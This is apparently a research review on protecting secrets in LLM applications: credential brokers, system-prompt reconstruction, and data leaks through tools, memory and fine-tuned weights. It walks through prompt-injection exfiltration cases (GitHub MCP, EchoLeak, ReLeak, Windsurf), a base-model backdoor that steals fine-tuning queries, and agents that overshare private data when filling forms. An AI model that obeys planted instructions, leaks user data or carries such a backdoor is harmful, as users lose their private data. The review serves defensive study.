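
| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connection with more privileges than the task needs | 20 | 15 |
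| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

The team deserves credit for including the fifth row, which a vendor has little reason to advertise. A broker hides the key but does not limit what the key permits. If the connection can delete records, an attacker who controls the model can request a deletion and the broker will authenticate it.

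*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which someone planted instructions in a public GitHub issue, and a developer's agent followed them by copying the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. Keeping the agent's token in a vault would have protected the token but not the repositories, because the attacker only needed the agent to use the token, which opened every repository the developer could reach. Ganesan proposes keys that each work for only one service and human approval for risky actions, but has not yet built a full implementation.

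In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that narrows authority by issuing a new token whenever one agent hands part of a job to another, covering only that part. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token. The size of that gap depends on how large the team made the simulated environment. The more useful finding is that the agent's reach depended on its task and did not change with the size of the system. An attacker can still misuse the one or two actions that remain. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such a product.

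In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) compared their own broker with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly, and the results were mixed. When a prompt asked for the key to a web service, both direct systems disclosed it every time and CapSeal never did. In the tests with SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, none of the three disclosed anything. The team also tried to get each system to use its credentials for something unauthorised, but none did, so that test could not show any benefit from the broker. Legitimate tasks all succeeded, and brokering added about a fifth of a millisecond or less to a typical call, so the delay is a poor reason not to use it.

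None of these is an independent test. The closest is hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, which reviews the architecture of Anthropic's current design but does not attack it. In that design, a proxy fetches access tokens from a vault, and neither the model nor the software that runs it sees them. hi120ki concludes that this eliminates token theft by prompt injection. That follows from the design for tokens in the vault, but it is less obvious for the tokens that give access to code repositories. Anthropic puts those in the sandbox's local Git settings at the start, and its post does not explain how they stay out of reach of code running in the same sandbox.

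So the case for brokering rests more on logic than on test results. That seems acceptable for the narrow claim that the model cannot disclose the key, because the logic is strong and the published tests are consistent with it. Claims about what an attacker can do through the broker need much better evidence.

### Rebuilding a prompt from ordinary answers

A developer can replace a key in the prompt with a name because the model can do the task without the key's value. But the task's rules are useful only if they change the model's answers, so the answers contain information about the rules.

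Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the real prompt is s or some alternative s′. Each answer y to a question x shifts the odds between the two by the ratio p(y | s, x; θ) / p(y | s′, x; θ). If s is the real prompt, the average shift in the logarithm of the odds is

D = E[ log p(y | s, x; θ) − log p(y | s′, x; θ) ],

which is positive unless the two prompts produce every answer with the same probability. After n independent answers the attacker expects to have gathered n × D of evidence. If D is zero, the attacker will never learn which prompt is real, but will hardly care, since a copy running on s′ would answer those questions just as well.

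This shows that the information is there, but not that it is easy to extract. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) recovered much of it with a fairly small model. They gave an assistant four innocent requests, such as to describe itself and to suggest questions it could answer, and asked for 16 short replies to each. A second model, with 222 million parameters, read the 64 replies and wrote out a likely system prompt. Training it on 25,000 pairs of prompts and replies had taken about four hours on one processor. A filter would have nothing to catch, because a normal customer might make any of these requests.

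They scored the results using cosine similarity, which compares the meaning of two texts as an embedding model represents it, and BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the texts share. They also asked GPT-4o whether the two prompts were likely to produce similar outputs.

| Prompts | Cosine similarity (max. 100) | BLEU (max. 100) | Judged likely to behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic prompts | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99.0% |
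| 103 public role-play prompts | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77.2% |
| 29 real GPT Store prompts | 89.9 | 6.4 | 65.5% |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because GPT-3.5 wrote those prompts to a fixed template and the inversion model had trained on thousands like them. The real prompts are a better guide, and the judge accepted 19 of 29 reconstructions of them. Extra training on 50 real prompts did not help. High cosine scores can also be misleading. On a set of prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, average similarity was 84, but the judge accepted fewer than half. The judge only read the original and reconstructed prompts, and the team did not run the reconstructed ones to see whether they worked.

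Ordinary answers often reveal an assistant's purpose and roughly how it behaves, but seldom the exact wording of its prompt. Reconstructing a prompt from these answers can therefore expose its rules, but misses anything the answers do not reflect. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that makes an assistant act as a historian until the user types a keyword, and then as a technology forecaster. An attacker who does not know the keyword recovers only the historian role. The same limit protects a random key in the prompt, because the assistant's description of itself does not depend on the key's value, so such a credential is exposed mainly to direct extraction.

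Newer methods need less material. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) works from five outputs and needs no training. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one output, but it does require training. The researchers generate text from the target model, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a new model on the result to predict the preceding token. After a short second stage of training on real prompts and responses, the new model reads a response backwards and continues into a prompt that might have produced it. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of token overlap. Their targets included two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-2 7B, and their basic setup is one prompt that produces one response. Recovering a system prompt of several thousand words that precedes a customer's question is much harder.

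Zheng and colleagues conclude from their own attacks that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". That looks too strong if it means that any model can be made to recite its prompt, because 50 models in the Nevan audit resisted. It is more plausible if it means that attackers can learn the substance of a prompt.

### Whether a prompt without secrets is worth protecting

A leaked system prompt can help an attacker even when it holds no secret. In one attack scenario in OWASP's entry, the prompt contains only prohibitions on offensive content, external links and running code. The attacker extracts it, learns what is prohibited, and uses prompt injection to get around the prohibitions. A developer might still reasonably stop worrying about disclosure if the prompt's substance will get out anyway, which is close to OWASP's position that disclosure is not itself the real risk.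 OWASP would answer that the prohibitions belonged in code outside the model, but most applications are not built that well, so leaking their prompts still helps attackers.

Some companies publish their prompts, which suggests that they expect little harm, but the published text may leave out much of the prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed and 31 published by Anthropic. For five Claude models with both an official and a leaked version, the official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. By a rough automatic classification, safety policy was the largest part of the official versions, at about 35%, while 57% of the leaked text concerned tools and how to use them.

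Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the leaked versions are accurate, though four of the five contained at least three-quarters of the official text word for word. If they are accurate, the company publishes the part that describes how Claude should behave and leaves out most of the operating instructions. Publishing a prompt is also less risky for a company like Anthropic than for most, since a rival who copies the prompt still lacks the model. Many vendors evidently want to keep their prompts private: in the same collection, 35 of the 62 vendors had some defence against extraction or injection in the prompts examined, and for most of them it was just an instruction not to disclose.

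Yang and colleagues make the commercial argument for secrecy, that a competitor can copy a product by copying its prompt, but they leave it to future work to test whether extracted prompts actually help anyone clone an application. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in one prompt from Tencent's CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt of Cline, another coding assistant, and that both prompts use the same sentence to introduce the assistant, with only the name changed. However, Cline is open source, so anyone could copy its prompt without a leak.

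A developer who suspects that another product uses a copy of its prompt may be able to look for evidence in that product's answers. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) proposes asking both products the same questions and checking whether the suspected copy's answers are closer to the original's than to those of an unrelated product in the same field. The test relies on answers depending on the prompt, which also makes it possible to reconstruct a prompt from them.

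The platforms disagree about how serious leaks are. Yang and colleagues reported their findings to all six. Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. The other four acknowledged the reports without assigning a severity. OpenAI says in its public policy that model safety issues do not fit well in a bug bounty programme because they are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly. The medium ratings support taking leaks seriously, but they are weak evidence about harmless prompts, because the leaks in the survey included API keys and home addresses.

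Yang and colleagues also cite Windsurf, a coding assistant, as a case where a leaked prompt led to a worse attack. The prompt plays a smaller role in the original account, Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. The researcher first read Windsurf's system prompt to see which tools the agent had, and noticed one that fetches web pages. A request for a web page can also carry data out, and Windsurf did not ask the user before making one. The researcher hid instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked Windsurf to analyse the file, the agent read the project's .env file, which often holds keys and passwords, and sent its contents to an outside server.

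The prompt was convenient for the researcher, who could probably have learned about the tool by watching the product work. A second attack in the same post sent data out through image links without using that tool. The recommended fixes are to require approval for untrusted addresses, keep a list of trusted ones, and stop loading images from anywhere else; they do not include hiding the prompt. The stolen secrets were in a file on the developer's machine that the agent had permission to open, and had never been in the system prompt.

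## Secrets that reach the model through tools, retrieval and memory

Like Windsurf, many agents pick up private data as they work. A coding agent reads configuration files, and an office assistant searches mail and shared documents before answering a question. A database tool may return a customer's whole record when the model needs only one field. Users also paste in passwords and contracts, and many products save notes from one session and load them into the next. An assistant's context can therefore be full of secrets even if the developer keeps them out of the system prompt.

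Coding agents are especially likely to come across keys. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which detected about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. It found at least one in 4.6% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned. A detection doesn't show that the key still worked, but an agent fixing a bug in one of those repositories may well read the key along with the code.

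### The path of one piece of data

Kenney and colleagues describe credential exposure as a chain of five stages: the credential enters the system, the system copies it, something triggers its disclosure or misuse, someone uses it, and it keeps working afterwards. Other private data can follow much the same path. For example, a customer might connect the travel planner to a mailbox that contains a booking confirmation with a passport number.

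1. The customer asks when the flight leaves. The planner searches the mailbox, and the application adds the whole confirmation to the context, including the passport number.
2. The application saves the conversation and writes the search result to a log for debugging. The planner also saves a memory note with the customer's travel details.
3. A month later, the customer asks for hotels in Lisbon. The application loads the memory note into the context, and the planner fetches a hotel's web page that contains hidden instructions.
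4. The model follows those instructions and requests a page from an outside server, with the passport number in the web address.
5. The server records the request. Its owner now has the number, which the customer can't cancel as quickly as a developer can revoke a key.

The system prompt plays no part in this. If the customer deletes the email after the second step, the copies in the log and the memory remain. Kenney and colleagues point out that a credential broker can eliminate the first two stages for keys. It can't do so for the departure time, because the model has to read it to answer. The planner didn't need the passport number for either question, however.

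Saved memory can also hold an attacker's instructions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in Copilot in 2026. The chain combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft has since patched the flaws.

### Attacks on Copilot and on a GitHub agent

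Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and chat history. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the team that found the flaw, explains how one email from outside the company could get that material out. The email's instructions were phrased as if for its human recipient, so Microsoft's injection filter did not flag them. The email also covered many subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about something else. Copilot then followed the instructions by putting sensitive data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, through a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker's server.

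According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context: the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the organisation's files and mail, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Keeping secrets out of the system prompt would have protected those names at most, and only if Microsoft had put them there. Ravia also says no administrator setting known to the team would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

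The GitHub case that Ganesan describes was a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, using repositories it had set up for the purpose. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which contained the planted instructions. Claude then opened a pull request that revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

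None of that information came from the system prompt, so removing secrets from the prompt would have made no difference. Narrower permissions would have stopped the attack, because reading issues in a public repository doesn't require access to private ones. Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, or enforcing a rule that it may use only one repository per session. It sells software for such rules, but the advice is sound even without the product. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users switch that off and stop watching what the agent does.

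The discoverers of EchoLeak, who now work at Cato Networks, went back to Copilot and published three more attacks on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. Again, the attacker only had to send an email, which the employee didn't need to open. The attacks differed in how the data left:

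- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it.
- Copilot created a document containing a web address, and Microsoft's own background software visited the address.
- Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions on its sandbox.

Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw in September and the other two in November. The researchers knew of no affected customers. The researchers could access emails, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to see, so keeping secrets out of the system prompt would not have helped here either.

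ReLeak also shows that a developer has to limit what an assistant can access, as well as what is already in its context. EchoLeak, as Ravia describes it, took data already in Copilot's context, but the planted instructions in ReLeak could make Copilot retrieve more.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another Copilot attack, also found by Varonis, in which a chain of flaws exposed one-time login codes, emails and meeting details after a single click. A login code is as much a secret as a password, and it arrives in the mailbox without a developer putting it there.

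All these accounts come from companies that sell security products, and they describe demonstrations rather than thefts. They are strong evidence that the routes existed, since Microsoft patched the flaws in Copilot, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals use them.

### Keys on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, launched in January 2026. People take part by directing an agent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched a nine-day archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for text that looked like sensitive information. They found 572 matches for API-key patterns, posted by 101 of the 27,269 agents. At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

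A pattern match shows only that a string has the format of a key. The string might be a placeholder from documentation, an expired key or one that a model made up, and the paper does not report testing whether any of them worked. About 51% of comments on the forum were exact duplicates, so many matches could also be the same string posted repeatedly.

A match also doesn't show where the string came from. The agent could have read it in its system prompt, a configuration file or another agent's post, or its owner could have told it to post the string. So the scan can't show how many of these apparent leaks would have been prevented by keeping secrets out of the system prompt.

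The paper's larger total of 25,376 "potential security issues" is harder to interpret. It includes 6,128 references to system prompts and 5,105 attempts to manipulate other agents, which are attacks rather than leaks. One agent produced 8,118 of the matches, all environment variables, network addresses or internal web addresses. Zhang, Mei and colleagues suggest that a few operators were running automated tools to extract such data, and they acknowledge that keyword detection may overcount or undercount. Even a few dozen live keys among the 572 strings would have been a serious problem for their owners, but nobody knows whether there were that many.

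### Giving the model only what the task needs

The travel planner's passport number suggests broadening the first recommendation to data minimisation, which means giving the model only the data that its task requires. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *AirGapAgent*. Their agents handled tasks such as booking a restaurant table for an invented user, whose profile held 26 facts, from favourite food to social security number. An outside party then asked for the facts one at a time, whether or not they were appropriate for the task.

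In the ordinary design, one model holds the whole profile and decides what to reveal. AirGapAgent puts another model in front of it, which reads the task and the profile and passes on only the relevant facts. Write t for the task, U for the user's full data and q for the outsider's question. The two designs answer with

A(q, t, U)  and  A(q, t, M(t, U)),

where A is the model that talks to the outsider and M is the minimiser. The outsider controls q, but M never receives q. However persuasive the question is, A can disclose only the facts that M let through, plus whatever it can guess from them.

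The attack added invented circumstances to each question to make disclosure seem reasonable. The table shows the results under attack for the easier part of the data, which covered 20 of the 26 facts.

| Model | Private facts protected, full profile | Private facts protected, minimised | Relevant facts supplied, full profile | Relevant facts supplied, minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
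| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% |

These large gains came with a loss of 7 to 17 percentage points in the share of relevant facts supplied. When the outsider asked plainly, minimisation helped much less. Gemini Ultra already protected 94.4% of private facts with the full profile. Minimisation raised that to 97.2% but cut the share of relevant facts it supplied from 98.9% to 88.7%. Gemini Ultra had also produced the labels for which facts were appropriate to share, so its scores are probably too high.

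The loss of usefulness is measured in missing facts rather than unfinished tasks, and one missing fact might ruin a booking or might not matter. Bagdasarian and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user when it lacks information, which seems sensible as long as it doesn't happen too often.

The minimiser also needs a precise description of the job. When the researchers gave it only the general domain, such as scheduling, the share of private facts it held back fell from 90% to 57%. It also let through some harmless-looking facts that can reveal others, such as email addresses, which often contain a name. With open-ended questions on the full set of facts, Gemini Ultra protected 84% under attack and supplied 80% of the relevant ones.

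*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on long chats and email threads that mixed relevant and irrelevant private details, which is closer to what real assistants receive than a neat list of 26 facts. Its 246 tasks run on working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and GitLab, a platform for software projects, and none involves an attack on the agent. In one task, an agent had to approve a colleague's code after reading a conversation, and its public comment also mentioned that someone would soon be away. A task counted as a leak if GPT-4o judged that any of the agent's actions contained irrelevant private information.

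With the default setup, agents based on GPT, Llama and Claude models leaked in 12% to 46% of tasks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the text before it reached the agent, much as AirGapAgent does, but found this ineffective. The most likely reason for the difference is the data, since deleting a field called "medications" is easier than finding every sentence in a chat that hints at an illness.

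In *AgentDAM*, a system prompt that explained data minimisation and had the model reason through it worked better, reducing leaks significantly with little loss of task performance. Instructions to keep a system prompt confidential have been much less effective, but they were tested against attackers who asked for the prompt. Nobody in *AgentDAM* asked for the private details, so the model only had to avoid disclosing them unnecessarily.

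Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reintroduced that competition in *GapLeak*. They built web forms for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake, and tested browser agents that ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The user gave the agent a short summary with all the information the task required except one field. The agent could also access more sensitive records, such as order history or insurance papers. The form asked for the missing field and encouraged the agent to add optional details, but it contained no hidden text or injected commands.

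Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. The over-disclosure score is the average of the share of sensitive categories that the agent submitted and the same share weighted by sensitivity. On the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% when the summary was complete and 58% when one field was missing. The agent searched for an answer and then submitted much of what it found, whereas a person would probably leave the field blank.

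The effect varied. In the job application, three models invented an email address in every run with the incomplete summary. They disclosed nothing sensitive but never completed the task. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because they no longer had to deal with a missing field and focused more on the form's suggestions.

Cheong and colleagues also set a strict standard by treating every optional field as unauthorised. On the medical form, agents filled in nearly all the family contacts even when the site did nothing to encourage it, but many patients would have done the same.

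The team then told the agents which sources they could open and which fields they could submit, and to leave the rest blank. The agents completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed information improperly in 77% of those, so about 7 in 100 attempts completed the task without improper disclosure.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation and least privilege are necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the agents could still open every other record. They were given a minimal summary and told not to look at the rest, which is like leaving a key in a model's prompt and asking the model not to reveal it. AirGapAgent's minimiser, by contrast, removed the data from the conversational model's reach.

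The researchers' own remedy checks each field just before the agent submits the form and removes unauthorised content. It eliminated over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering task success any further. The researchers had specified in advance what each of their four forms legitimately needed, but a check in a real product would have to know this for every new form. The check also runs only after the data has entered the context and perhaps the logs.

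*Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on the user's side, before the agent sees a web page. It scores every element of the page from 0 to 10 on sensitivity and on how necessary it is to the task. A login code would score high on sensitivity in any task, but would be necessary only when the user is logging in.

### Why minimisation has a floor

Suppose minimisation worked perfectly, so that an assistant could reach only the items its task requires. By the earlier formula, its expected harm would be

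expected harm = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ,

where the sum runs over those items, and p and h are the chance and the harm of disclosure, as before. For a restaurant booking, the sum contains a name and a phone number. For an assistant that summarises the user's inbox, it contains the inbox. No filter can shrink the sum further without making the summary worse, and an assistant that must read the mail can leak the mail.

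A mail assistant also has to read messages from strangers, any of which may contain instructions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, calls the three conditions that make such thefts possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A mail assistant necessarily meets the first two. Unless training can make the model reliably ignore injected instructions, the developer's main remaining option is to block the ways the assistant can send data out.

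It is hard to identify every route by which data can leave a system. Two of the ReLeak attacks sent data out through Microsoft's own services, which the designers presumably had not considered a risk. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an even less obvious route. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, which could not contact each other directly but could all reach an internal store of software packages. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found that one account's container could attach notes to items in that store and another account's container could read them. They got ChatGPT to fetch a victim's email from a connected Gmail account and pass it to the attacker's session within a single ordinary reply. OpenAI has closed that route.

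Splitting up the work can help with some tasks. An assistant could summarise each message in a separate context with no tools, so that instructions in a hostile email couldn't expose other mail. But a question that involves several messages, such as whether two meetings clash, brings private and untrusted text together again. If the assistant also answers mail, private text could still leak through its replies, which the developer can't block without removing the feature. Having a person approve each reply before it is sent protects the user as long as that person reads the replies.

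## Secrets that fine-tuning puts into the model's weights

Suppose the travel company fine-tunes its planner on two years of customer conversations, some of which contain passport numbers. After training, the application doesn't need to load those conversations into the context, but the model may still reproduce some of the passport numbers from its weights.

Weights are a worse place for private data than the context in two respects. An application can check who is asking before it adds a document to the context, but every user's question runs through the same weights, which have no access controls. Also, to remove a memorised number, a developer has to retrain from an earlier model without the records that contain it, or try machine unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress particular information and has had mixed results.

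### Memorisation, extraction and exposure

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training data when its weights store that data in some form, and the data is extracted when the model's output reproduces it. A model can't reproduce data from its weights without having memorised it, but it can memorise data that nobody manages to extract.

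Researchers usually test for extraction by splitting a training example into a beginning and an end. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines the example as discoverably extractable if the model, given the beginning, generates the exact ending. This test requires access to the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) also defines extractable memorisation, where an attacker without the data finds a prompt that makes the model produce the example.

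A match between a model's output and its training data is evidence of memorisation only if it is unlikely to be a coincidence. For ordinary text, Cooper puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A random key can be shorter, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same 16 random characters by chance. A matching name is weaker evidence, since a model can guess a common surname without having seen the record.

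Exposure is a more sensitive measure, introduced in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The tester plants a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training data. After training, the tester ranks every possible value of the secret by how probable the model makes it. If there are N candidates and the true one has rank r,

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

In an example from AIhub's *evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (2019), the canary was a sentence giving the "random number" 281265017. The trained model did not produce the number when given only the words before it, but completed it correctly when also given the first four digits. It also ranked the full number above all other nine-digit numbers. With a billion candidates, rank 1 gives an exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or about 29.9 bits. Rank 1,000 would give 19.9 bits, and a model that had never seen the canary would average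 about 1.4 bits.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes that the maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. A score of 20 bits can therefore be the maximum for one kind of secret but middling for another. Calculating exposure also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide, so a developer can detect memorisation that an outsider could not yet exploit.

### API keys and patients' names

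In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on code that contained API keys, with 100 keys from each of five services. When they gave the models similar code and took the most likely continuation, they recovered on average 28, 30 and 44 of every 100 keys from the three models. Their own method, which needs only the text of the target model's answers, trains a local copy on those answers and searches the copy for more keys. This raised the averages to 35, 35 and 49.

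The simple method recovered 51 to 59 of the Google keys but only 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys, possibly because the formats differ in length and the model has to get every character right. The new method also produced many false keys. Under the mildest changes to the code, about 24% of plausible Google candidates were real, compared with only about 2% of plausible OpenAI candidates. An attacker would have to test the candidates against the live service, which might detect the attempts.

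Zhao and colleagues also obtained keys from Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found each one in public code on GitHub. They did not test whether the keys worked. These examples provide little evidence about private fine-tuning data, since anyone could have found the keys with a search, but they suggest that deployed models can store credentials.

Training inputs can also contain private data that the developer doesn't want the model to produce. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared in the inputs but had no role in the plans. The team gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, then compared the output with all the names in the data.

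A Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced 9,638 matches with the private records before fine-tuning and 11,754 after. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 8,379 to 7,564. Because the records were private, the matches before fine-tuning were presumably guesses at common names or copies from the text supplied. Most of the raw matches are therefore poor evidence of memorisation, but some memorisation is likely in the smaller model, since fine-tuning made it more confident about the true names.

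### What makes memorisation worse

The most careful study of training choices is *TRAP*, by Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They split each data set in half and trained one model on each half. For a secret in the first half, they measured

advantage = average of [log p(token; θ) − log p(token; θ_ref)],

where the average runs over the secret's tokens, θ is the model trained on that half, and θ_ref is the model trained on the other half. Both models can learn what an address looks like. Only one has seen this particular address, so a large difference points to memorisation rather than a good guess.

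The data were student essays, invented job applications, and clinical cases with invented patient identifiers. For the clinical cases, the team removed the case description after training and tested whether the model could give the diagnosis from the identifier alone. Validation loss, the error on text held out from training, was best after a certain number of epochs (passes through the data), but memorisation kept rising until about ten times that number. Memorisation was also greater with smaller data sets and higher learning rates. Each record is therefore at more risk in a narrow task with a few hundred examples than in a broad one with many thousands.

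Stopping training when validation loss was lowest removed much of the memorisation but protected unusual records least. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples with random answers into a training set of 2,000. The model memorised those 20 more strongly than when it trained on them alone. The ordinary examples kept improving the validation loss, so training continued for several more epochs, each of which repeated the 20 random examples. Validation loss can therefore look healthy while the model memorises the few records that matter almost perfectly.

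Repeating records in the fine-tuning data appears to increase memorisation. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) duplicated 30% of its medical records tenfold and found significantly more memorisation of those records. Szep and colleagues found that a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it, but the duplication experiment is better evidence of cause because it repeated whole records chosen at random. In Szep and colleagues' hospital data, frequent names also appeared in different places, such as document headers, which the model memorised only at a much higher learning rate.

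Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that larger models memorised more when they were trained for too long, but found no consistent effect of model size when training stopped at the best validation loss.

Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, so the model uses W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers leaves less room to store individual examples, so the model ought to memorise less.

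LoRA sometimes reduces memorisation. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports near-zero memorisation with LoRA in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, using a measure based on plagiarism. That measure detects copied passages, so it can miss short identifiers that a model has stored. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), models still memorised pairs of names and identity numbers after 20 epochs of LoRA, with results similar to those of other fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also recovered keys from models trained with LoRA. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that raising LoRA's rank increases memorisation up to a plateau. There are other good reasons to use LoRA, but it is not a reliable privacy measure.

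### Theft through the base model

The company that supplies an open model can plant a backdoor for stealing the data that developers later use to fine-tune it. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models to respond to a hidden instruction by repeating queries they had seen in training. After a developer fine-tunes such a model on private data and puts it online, the supplier can send the hidden instruction to retrieve the developer's queries. Attackers usually poison training data to change a model's behaviour, but this backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact and exposes data added later.

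The team fine-tuned four models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples. In the most successful realistic test, the attack recovered 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the attacker knew how the queries began, it recovered up to 94.9%. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of request recovered 9.1% of queries without the backdoor and 39.6% with it, so the backdoor accounts for most, but not all, of the leakage.

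The attack depends on a training setting. The loss formula given earlier covers only the desired outputs y. Several open frameworks by default also train the model to predict the inputs:

L(θ) = − Σ [log p(x; θ) + log p(y | x; θ)].

The added term rewards the model for memorizing customers' questions. Turning it off should weaken the attack, and the developer loses little if the assistant only has to write answers.

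Other defences did less well. Developers can test whether the base model is suspiciously good at reciting training queries, but a supplier who uses a nonsensical trigger evades this check. More fine-tuning made extraction easier. The attacker must be the model's supplier, or someone who tampered with the model before the developer got it, so the risk depends on where developers get the models they fine-tune on sensitive data.

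### Traces of narrow training

Even if nobody can extract a single record, someone with the weights may be able to tell what the model trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning. They ran both versions on ordinary web text and recorded activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for each token. For each of the first five positions j they calculated

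δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

The differences were related to the fine-tuning even though the text was not. When the team added a scaled δⱼ to the model's activations, its answers became more like the training material. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking talked about cake recipes when asked for a joke.

An AI agent that could see these results identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the purpose of 39%, even with ten times as many questions. For specific details, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

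The method needs the weights of both versions, so it threatens developers who publish a fine-tuned model or have one stolen, but not those who only offer a chat service. It also recovers topics and some facts rather than details such as passport numbers. The 33 models were made for research and had unusually uniform training data, and the traces were weaker in more realistic specialised models. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text largely removed the traces, but it also made the fine-tuning less narrow and the models learned the intended facts somewhat less well.

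### Whether fine-tuning revives old data

Fine-tuning might also bring back private data from a model's earlier training. In *The Janus Interface* (2023), Chen, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few known pairs of names and email addresses, then asked for other people's addresses. With ten examples, they recovered nearly 70% of the addresses they tested on GPT-3.5, for less than $20. On GPT-2, they recovered up to 35% of addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron.

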